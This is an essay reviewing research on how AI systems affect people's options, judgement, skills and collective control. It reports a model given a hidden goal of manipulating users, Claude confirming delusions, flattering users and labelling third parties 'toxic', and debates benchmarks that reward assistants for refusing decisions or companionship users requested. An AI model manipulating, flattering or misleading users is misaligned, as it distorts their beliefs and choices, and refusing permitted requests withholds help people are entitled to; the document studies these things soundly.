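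Bargaining differs from competing for a job because both sides can gain from a deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated AI agents haggling for consumers and sellers. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers did when both sides had strong ones. In Anthropic's staff market, AI agents struck 186 deals in the run that led to real exchanges, including some their owners might never have arranged themselves. Participants couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for what sellers had asked for. Giving everyone the stronger model would remove the unfair advantage and still let these trades happen.

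## Judgement: whether people's choices remain their own

People can have many options, and a good chance of attaining any of them, and still choose because of a false belief or someone else's values. Suppose a resident has a strong case against her eviction, and version B of the AI service would reliably help her with it. A chatbot wrongly tells her that tenants always lose, so she never asks for help. She still has eight options, or 3 bits. A goal-attainment measure would show a loss only if the assessor's model of her behaviour included the false belief. If the chatbot instead persuaded her that decent people don't fight their landlords, even that measure would show no change, because it covers how well she could pursue each goal, not how she acquired the goals she has.

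### Interfering with options, preferences and choices

Foster describes Jill, a new graduate who has decided to become a teacher, and imagines three kinds of manipulation that could have led to that decision. Under agenda manipulation, she might have preferred civil engineering, but her society had ruled out that and most other occupations as unsuitable for women. Under preference manipulation, people in her village might have pressed her to adopt the preferences of a local chieftain. Under choice manipulation, a government official might have made the choice for her. Foster argues that even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, a badly flawed process may change how we judge the outcome.

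Measures of options can detect agenda manipulation. They can also detect choice manipulation if the assessor counts only the options Jill could obtain by choosing them. Preference manipulation is harder to detect, because Jill is still free to become an engineer but no longer wants to.

Some changes of preference are harmless. A friend might have put Jill off engineering by describing the work accurately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. It gives someone facts and reasons she can examine for herself. Manipulation bypasses her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In their view, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect her ability to decide, but it does "outcome harm" only if it changes her beliefs or behaviour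 in a way that is bad for her. An assessor can look for process harm without knowing what she wants, so this part of the test is nearly goal-independent.

The researchers ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half.

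In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, and both changed them more often than the cards did. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor measure of a system's influence. Measuring influence doesn't reveal manipulation either, since some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The results also varied by subject and country, and the model was told to persuade, so they don't show how often ordinary assistants manipulate people.

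### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues offer a definition that covers false beliefs as well as borrowed values. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgements are not authentically her own;
- her actions, or actions that others take for her, are at odds with her values.

An interaction with an AI system is disempowering if it moves a person toward false beliefs, values that aren't her own, or actions that don't reflect her values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above conservation. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and submit an AI-written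 comment that misstates her position.

The definition of situational empowerment deliberately leaves out people's resources and options, as well as most of their skills. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, while a millionaire deceived by a chatbot is not. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less situationally empowered, unless the skill was part of how she perceives the world, judges it or acts on her values. An assessor therefore needs to measure both situational empowerment and people's options, as Jill's case illustrates.

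| What happened to Jill | A similar effect of AI | Do her options shrink? | Is she situationally disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society ruled out engineering for women | Hiring software rejects every woman who applies | Yes | Not for that reason alone |
| Villagers pressed her to adopt the chieftain's preferences | A chatbot pressures her into wanting a different career | No | Yes, if the new preference conflicts with her own values |
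| An official chose for her | An AI agent accepts a job in her name | Yes, if she can't reverse it | Only if the job conflicts with her values |

The last row shows where the definition differs from Foster's view. If the official or the agent happened to pick the job she wanted, her situation would match her values, so she would not be disempowered under the definition. Foster would still see a flaw in the process, and if the agent had tricked her, the case would count as process harm in Akbulut and colleagues' sense.

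### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition to about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Transcripts seldom show a person's values or what the person did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interests.

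To protect privacy, software did the reading. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The software then grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries of each group, so researchers never saw an individual user's messages. Anthropic's own account of the study gives these rates:

| Potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
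|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases could still affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

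The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have disempowerment potential and to show signs of actual disempowerment. An average across all users would therefore understate the risk to people who are already struggling.

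In most of these conversations, users asked for what the AI gave them. When beliefs were at stake, the AI usually agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, often about what another person was thinking. It rarely made things up. When values were at stake, it often passed judgement on people outside the conversation, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". When actions were at stake, it commonly wrote complete messages for the user to send. Some users asked 50 to 100 times in one conversation what to send next to someone they were courting, and when to send it.

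A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), also found that Claude flatters people more on personal subjects. About 6% of the million conversations studied involved someone seeking advice on what to do. Anthropic reports finding flattery or undue agreement in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

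Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had cut off relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". The software detected no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but someone who has taken on another's values may never notice, and someone who regrets a decision may not return to tell the chatbot.

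### How far to trust the figures

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. But the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error could count a harmless conversation as mild or a moderate one as severe. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If the software wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases it found would be mistakes. It would also have missed some cases, because the first screening left out about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

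The study covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately. Outsiders can rarely check such results, because they must rely on a company's own analyses or on public datasets that contain more casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude data, an approach that could eventually help.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Personal subjects also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

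The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

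User approval was above average for conversations with disempowerment potential overall, but it fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but people can't rate an answer poorly for misleading them if they still believe it.

This creates a risk that training on approval will make assistants worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its picks were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so it didn't correct the problem or encourage it much.

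### Does "authentic" smuggle in a view of good aims?

Sharma and colleagues don't specify which values are good. They use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person in many situations, and they think each person has to discover her own. A conservationist and a property developer could both be empowered in the forest example. But an assessor has to know someone's values to tell whether an action fits them, so the second and third parts of the definition are not goal-independent.

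The definition also favours a particular way of arriving at one's aims. A nun who has vowed obedience may believe it is right to live by someone else's judgement, and may not think of her values as something to discover alone. If Jill has admired the chieftain since childhood, she may have no earlier preferences that are more truly hers. It is then hard to say which of her wishes an assessor should count, as it is when people adapt their preferences to what they can get.

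One possible test is whether Jill would still stand by her choice if she knew how she had come to make it. This leaves her free to want anything, including to obey others. But thinking about the question might change her values, and an AI that helped her think about it could influence her answer.

Regret is easier to observe but ambiguous. Someone who sends an AI-written message to a former partner may regret it because it didn't express what she felt, or because it did and the partner still turned her down.

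Applying the first part of the definition requires someone to decide which beliefs are false, although this part seems more neutral. That decision is easy when the belief is about an appeal deadline but harder when it is about religion. The study's examples of severe potential include an AI confirming that users were prophets or had divine callings, and its list of ways to distort beliefs includes tarot readings. Many people would share those judgements, but some believers would not. An assessor can reduce the problem by reporting factual errors separately from disputed beliefs and checking whether the AI gave reasons that the user could examine.

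### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Since people's values are hard to observe, some researchers test how assistants behave. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025, since revised), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting on her environment. They used an AI model to write 3,000 test messages, 500 for each of six behaviours they think support agency. The table gives average scores for 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

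| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for advice but omits a crucial detail | Asking for the detail | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit | Accepting the value and helping on that basis | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement | Correcting it without being asked | 39.6% |
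| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem but not the answer | Guiding the user towards the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to become a partner, friend or professional adviser | Declining and explaining the limits | 33.0% |

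Each reply starts with ten points, and another AI model, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for faults. In one learning test, a student asked why a statistic fell as she added variables to her analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she add some random variables and watch what happened, and kept all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer, and lost seven points for doing so and eleven for related faults, which left it with zero.

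To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while an individual's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. This makes o3 a reasonable stand-in for a group of people, but the people disagreed about what supports agency. The scores also depend heavily on what the researchers chose to penalise.

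Overall scores ranged from 18.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 54.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four latest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which many older ones almost never did. But newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

Overall scores also combine tests that reward opposite behaviours, since an assistant does well on value manipulation by going along with the user but does well on decisions and social boundaries by resisting her. Anthropic's models scored higher overall than any other developer's but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. That low score may partly reflect a strict test. If a user's love of palindromes was costing her money, a friend who pointed this out would be using rational persuasion, but an assistant that steered her towards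 the money would lose points.

Sturgeon and colleagues later gave 600 of the tests to nine models from 2026. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% and 71.3%, while the other seven scored between 30.9% and 44.2%. The average score for leaving decisions to the user was 30 points higher when the researchers told a model to support the user's autonomy than when they told it to follow requests directly. The company that deploys a model usually writes such instructions, so an assessor needs to test the service as people will use it.

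A single message can't show how an assistant behaves when someone persists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. In one case, a user was weighing two jobs and the assistant began with its own recommendation. Models supported independent reasoning less often when the simulated user was a teenager.

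The researchers designed the simulated users to provoke failures, and expert reviewers thought that about 70% of a sample pushed hard, so these results reflect behaviour under pressure. Experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The conversations involved no real people, so neither benchmark can show whether anyone made better decisions or kept more control over their life.

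### Is choosing to defer a loss?

People sensibly rely on doctors, lawyers and route planners. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions at odds with a person's values. But their ratings of disempowerment potential don't separate these cases from harmless deference. Someone who regularly asks "what should I do?" about important matters is rated as having at least moderate potential for distorted actions, even if the advice suits her perfectly. The rates therefore include some people who delegated wisely.

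Delegating a decision can also free people to pursue other aims. Someone who lets an assistant choose her insurance may save an evening and lose nothing she cares about. Delegating a choice of means like this is less worrying than delegating a choice of ends, such as whether a marriage is worth saving, because she can judge the insurance by what she already wants from it.

The risk grows as people rely more on AI advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the more a person's behaviour follows an adviser, the less she can guarantee for herself regardless of what the adviser says. This holds even if her goals never change and she remains free to ignore the advice. Giving people final approval may not help much. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that someone can make the final choice to use an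 AI-written text without controlling what it does. For example, a resident might sign an AI-written complaint she hasn't read. Deference is safer when a person can check the advice, understands the reasons for it and can take the decision back.

### When an assistant refuses

HumanAgencyBench rewards an assistant for refusing to make an important decision for a user, even when she says she is too stressed to make it herself. The refusal takes away an option she asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that an AI shouldn't settle something like whether to quit a job after one brief exchange. That is a good reason to ask more questions, but a weaker reason to refuse to give an opinion after a long, well-informed conversation.

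The typical reply in their tests expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. A friend might do the same without taking over the decision. But even the specialists in the data-analysis trial usually chose the option the AI recommended, so a recommendation can settle a matter that the user thinks is still open. An assistant could reduce that effect by first giving the arguments for each option and saying what would change its advice.

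Companionship raises a similar conflict. Few people would object to the benchmark deducting points when an assistant promises things it can't do, such as checking in on the user. But it also deducts points for agreeing to a companion relationship at all, which overrides the wishes of an adult who may know exactly what she is choosing. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider a companion role appropriate, especially for an AI built for that purpose.

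Some evidence supports caution. In the Claude data, users with stronger attachments were more likely to show signs of actual disempowerment, and in the three-week study of flattering chatbots, people became less satisfied with their real social interactions. But a refusal may leave someone with nobody to talk to. About a quarter of the Claude conversations with marked signs of dependence involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in an acute crisis.

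An assistant could let users decide in advance how much it should push back, much as gamblers can ask a casino to refuse them entry. For example, a woman could tell it when she is calm to question her before drafting any message to her former husband, so the restriction would be her own choice. The tests with different instructions suggest that current models would often follow such an instruction.

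## Skills and dependence: whether the gains last

A person can have more options with an AI system, and use them with good judgement, yet be worse off than before she had it when it stops working. To detect this, an assessor needs to measure three things: assisted ability, which is what she can do with the AI; unassisted ability, which is what she could do if she lost it today; and recoverable ability, which is what she could do without it after a set time to relearn.

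Suppose a bookkeeper could handle 12 clients before she had an AI assistant and can now handle 30. If the assistant failed, she might manage only 6 because she is out of practice, but get back to 11 after three months. A trainee who has always used the assistant may also handle 30 clients with it. Three months of working without it would increase the number of clients the trainee could handle alone by much less, because she would be learning the work for the first time.

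### If the operator withdraws the service

In version B of the advice-office example, the AI service offers eight sure options, or 3 bits, compared with 2 bits at the old office. Let q be the chance that the operator has withdrawn the service by the time a resident needs help. If residents have forgotten how to manage without it, withdrawal leaves them with one option, which is 0 bits. A resident's expected power is then:

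3 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 3(1 − q)

This falls below the old office's 2 bits once q exceeds one third. If residents keep their old skills, they can still get the original four things done after a withdrawal, so they have 2 bits instead of none:

3 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 3 − q

Because q can't exceed 1, this never falls below 2. Residents who keep their skills lose nothing compared with the old office, even if withdrawal is certain.

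Most real cases lie in between, because people can relearn. Suppose relearning their old skills takes residents a fraction f of the following year, and they have 0 bits until they finish and 2 bits afterwards. Their expected power, averaged over that year, is 3 − q(1 + 2f).

| Chance of withdrawal | Skills lost for the whole year | Skills relearnt in three months | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|---|
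| 10% | 2.7 bits | 2.85 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 40% | 1.8 bits | 2.4 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 70% | 0.9 bits | 1.95 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Worse than the old office if q exceeds | 1/3 | 2/3 | Never worse |

Even a small yearly risk of losing the service adds up. If the operator has a 5% chance of withdrawing it each year, the chance that it will be gone within eight years is just over one third. The averages also hide urgent cases, because a resident who faces eviction in ten days can't use a skill that would take her three months to recover.

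The one-third threshold comes from averaging bits. An assessor could instead treat the risk of withdrawal, q, as a lower chance of attaining seven of the eight goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can then be applied, with ζ as the preference for reliability. On that measure, the service is worse than the old office when q exceeds 57% for ζ = 1, or 35% for ζ = 2. All these figures assume that the old office would have stayed open, but a town short of money might have closed it.

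### Planning for an AI that fails

An AI system that tries to increase people's power, and expects to keep working, has little reason to ensure that they could cope without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system account for this risk by planning as if, at any step, it might stop working, start acting at random or even start trying to reduce people's power.

They say a system that might stop working should assume a chance of failure per step greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor it applies to people's future power at each step. If γ is 0.99, for example, the system must assume a risk above 1% per step, so its expected time to failure is under 100 steps. It plans roughly 100 steps ahead, so a much rarer failure would hardly affect its choices.

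The calculation represents a system turning against people by reversing the sign of their power from the moment the system is corrupted. The system should then avoid positions where a corrupted version of it could do great damage.

Each kind of failure would test version B differently. If the service stopped, residents would depend on their own skills. If it gave random answers, they would also need to notice that something was wrong. If it worked against them, the outcome would depend mostly on how much access it had to their affairs. A service that can sign documents in a resident's name could do harm that her old skills couldn't undo, so it should score lower than one that only gives advice, even if both offer the same eight options.

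Heitzig and Potham have not tested this proposal, and it could make a system less helpful. A resident who wants a form filed today may not want to learn how to file it. But their pause-button model also gives a reason to limit dependence, because the more people depend on the AI, the lower the chance of being paused it tolerates. If its help adds 20 bits to a person's power instead of 10, that chance roughly halves.

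### Taking the AI away from learners

Researchers can measure unassisted ability by giving AI to a randomly chosen group of people, then testing everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with mathematics students. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

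Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students whose chatbot gave hints without revealing answers solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, and did about as well as them on the test. Measuring only the practice sessions would have overstated how much students learned from either chatbot.

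Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI assistance. In three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, some participants could use a chatbot that had the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

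| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

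In the second experiment, 61% of people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap, although their scores before using it were similar.

The more likely explanations are that the AI users had practised less and that unaided work felt more tedious after instant answers, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persevere.

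*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested programmers on a task closer to real work. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half had an AI assistant. They all then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% gap (it is closer to 15%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

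The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, and those with AI ran into one, so the group without AI had more practice at fixing them. Four people who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked the AI only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach. The study covers about an hour with a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that do the whole task.

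In two pilots of the study, 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A school or employer that runs a withdrawal test by simply asking people not to use AI could easily measure assisted ability by mistake.

Evidence from ordinary use covers more people but gives less certainty about causes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, spanning nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easier to hand to a chatbot with ones that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning.

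*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a practice pattern that the paper associates with AI went with slower skill growth, but this link did not appear among people on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of these contests, where AI is banned, those who had moved furthest towards the pattern tended to do better. The paper attributes this to the contests selecting people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it.

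Companies' usage data can't settle how common either outcome is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data show people using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### When AI tutoring improves later work

Some trials have found that AI improves what students can do afterwards. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi studied 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and rewrote any they weren't happy to send. Students who received this help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students whose tutors worked without AI.

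This is encouraging, because the new problems tested whether students could apply what they had learnt. However, the trial compared AI tutoring with human tutoring, so it can't show how much better either is than studying alone. It also provides little evidence about chatbots that no tutor supervises.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils who used the platform improved more on long written answers. Medly, which owns the platform, funded the evaluation, some pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short, so the paper calls for further trials before anyone treats the result as settled.

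These results are compatible with the losses in other experiments. AI seems most likely to harm learning when it does the work people would have learnt from, and most likely to help when it gets them to do that work better. The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey suggests that avoiding harm is easier than producing a gain, since its users did far better in practice but no better in the test.

### Doctors who already had the skill

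Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, test whether experts lose their skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

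In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients on days when the software was off and 25.3% on days when it was on.

After the software arrived, detection was about 3 percentage points higher on days with it than on days without it. But detection with the software was still about 3 points lower than before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. If using AI lowers unassisted ability, comparing people with and without AI once they are used to it will overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the results of earlier trials.

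Other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. A specialist in medical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggests the heavier workload could be responsible. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

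A later trial in Norway did not show the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The differences were not statistically significant, and the results make it unlikely that detection fell by as much as the main Polish estimate.

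The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. It was 36.3% after they lost the software, which was not a clear improvement on their starting rate once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, so their results are less certain. All the doctors went through the three periods in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a gain or a loss.

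The two studies also measured slightly different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of looking less carefully might persist while doctors expect the software back the next day, then fade once they know it has gone. In that case, AI would lower unassisted ability but leave recoverable ability intact. To find out, researchers would need to withdraw the software and test the same doctors repeatedly over the following months.

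### Is a lost skill a lost means?

Many drivers who rely on satellite navigation can no longer find their way with a paper map. Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the Polish study, told MedPage Today (2025) that doctors may be experiencing the same "Google Maps effect". He meant this as a warning, but the comparison can also be reassuring. A driver with satellite navigation can reach more places, more reliably, than she could with a map, and she can use the time she would have spent practising map-reading to learn something else. As long as the navigation works, she has more means to pursue her aims, even though she has lost a skill.

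That argument depends on a secure supply. Several governments run separate satellite systems, and any suitable receiver can use their open signals without an account. Interference can block the signals in an area, but no company can cut off a particular driver. The operator of version B, however, can refuse one resident or close the service to everyone. A resident who can't manage without it is in a weaker position if the operator raises the price. A model running on her own computer would avoid these risks.

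A person who relies on an AI also has less power if she can no longer tell when it is wrong. Suppose version B gives correct help 90% of the time, and a resident with the old skills would catch and fix half the mistakes. She would succeed 95% of the time and have 2.85 bits of individual power with ζ = 2. Without those skills, she would succeed 90% of the time and have 2.70 bits, even if the operator never withdrew the service. This loss shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, so it is a weaker reason to keep a skill for a task the AI does almost perfectly. The programmers' low scores on finding errors matter more if people still have to check AI-written code.

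Some skills also serve many more aims than others. Map-reading helps mainly with travel, whereas reading helps with tenancy agreements, medicine labels, novels and learning almost anything else. Liu and colleagues argue that people need fractions and reading comprehension to learn algebra and critical reasoning, even though a machine can do the simpler tasks. An AI that reads documents aloud can replace part of what reading provides. It would clearly help the resident who reads poorly, but she would still depend on it for every aim that involves a document.

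The ability to learn is the hardest to replace, because it determines how quickly people can recover other skills. If years of instant answers from AI made people less willing to persist with difficult problems, they would be less able to recover many skills at once. Experiments so far have been too short to show whether this happens.

Not everyone needs to keep every skill. A town could pay a few clerks to stay in practice, just as drivers rely on mechanics to repair their cars. This works well when people need help at different times. But if the AI is withdrawn, everyone is affected at once. Three clerks who each handle ten cases a day would need about 33 working days to help 1,000 residents with one case each. The town would also need to have kept the records and authority its clerks need to take decisions back from the operator.

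## Collective influence over the economy, the state and culture

Residents would also have to act together to take decisions back from an operator. Voting, striking, collective bargaining and keeping a tradition alive all require other people, so measures that score one person at a time barely capture these joint means.

Suppose the town owned the old advice office, and its 10,001 voters could decide by a yes-or-no vote whether to add medical appeals. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one resident's vote changes the result about 0.8% of the time, which gives her about 0.00005 bits of control over it. Version B of the AI service, in which every request succeeds, raises each resident's score from 2 bits to 3, but the operator now decides what the service offers. Even after subtracting the lost vote, each resident gains almost exactly 1 bit. Adding up the scores doesn't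 reveal the residents' collective loss of control, because all 10,001 votes total less than half a bit.

People can also deplete a shared resource through individually sensible choices. In a model described by MIT, people who get good information from AI put less effort into the learning that builds public knowledge. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs what each person gains. The model also has a tipping point that depends on whether a community's stock of knowledge stays above a critical level. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown where that level lies.

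Groups that give people a common voice may also weaken. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* suggests that many unions, churches and other associations have become services whose members pay a monthly fee but don't know one another. A union member may get better legal advice than before but be unable to organize a strike with other members.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing it. The argument has four main premises:

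- Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work and cooperation.
- AI that can replace human labour and judgement removes that need.
- Formal controls, such as votes and consumer choice, then weaken too.
- Losses in one domain spread to the others.

If all four hold, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case to keep themselves alive. This is a forecast about more capable AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is and what anyone could do about it.

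Taxation illustrates the first premise most clearly. A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when people are healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway is the obvious counterexample because it is both rich in oil and democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, army and oil platforms, so its experience tests only part of the premise.

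Institutions also look after many people who will never work or pay much tax, such as those with very severe disabilities, so law and compassion clearly have some influence. However, the people who vote and pay for these protections have had leverage of their own, and no society has tested whether the protections would last if hardly anyone had leverage.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that institutions may serve people less well today than the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. If so, people have less to lose, but dependence on AI could also take hold faster.

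### Owning the AI instead of working

People who own AI could live on what it earns, and governments could tax it to support everyone else. In that case, people would not become poor just because their work was no longer needed.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy held almost all the capital in most societies, yet it lost its dominance as industry grew. The comparison with today's capital owners is imperfect, because a modern saver can spread her money across the whole stock market, or ask an AI to invest it, so she need not be stuck with the equivalent of farmland. Many aristocratic families also stayed rich, which suggests that owners can lose influence long before they lose their wealth.

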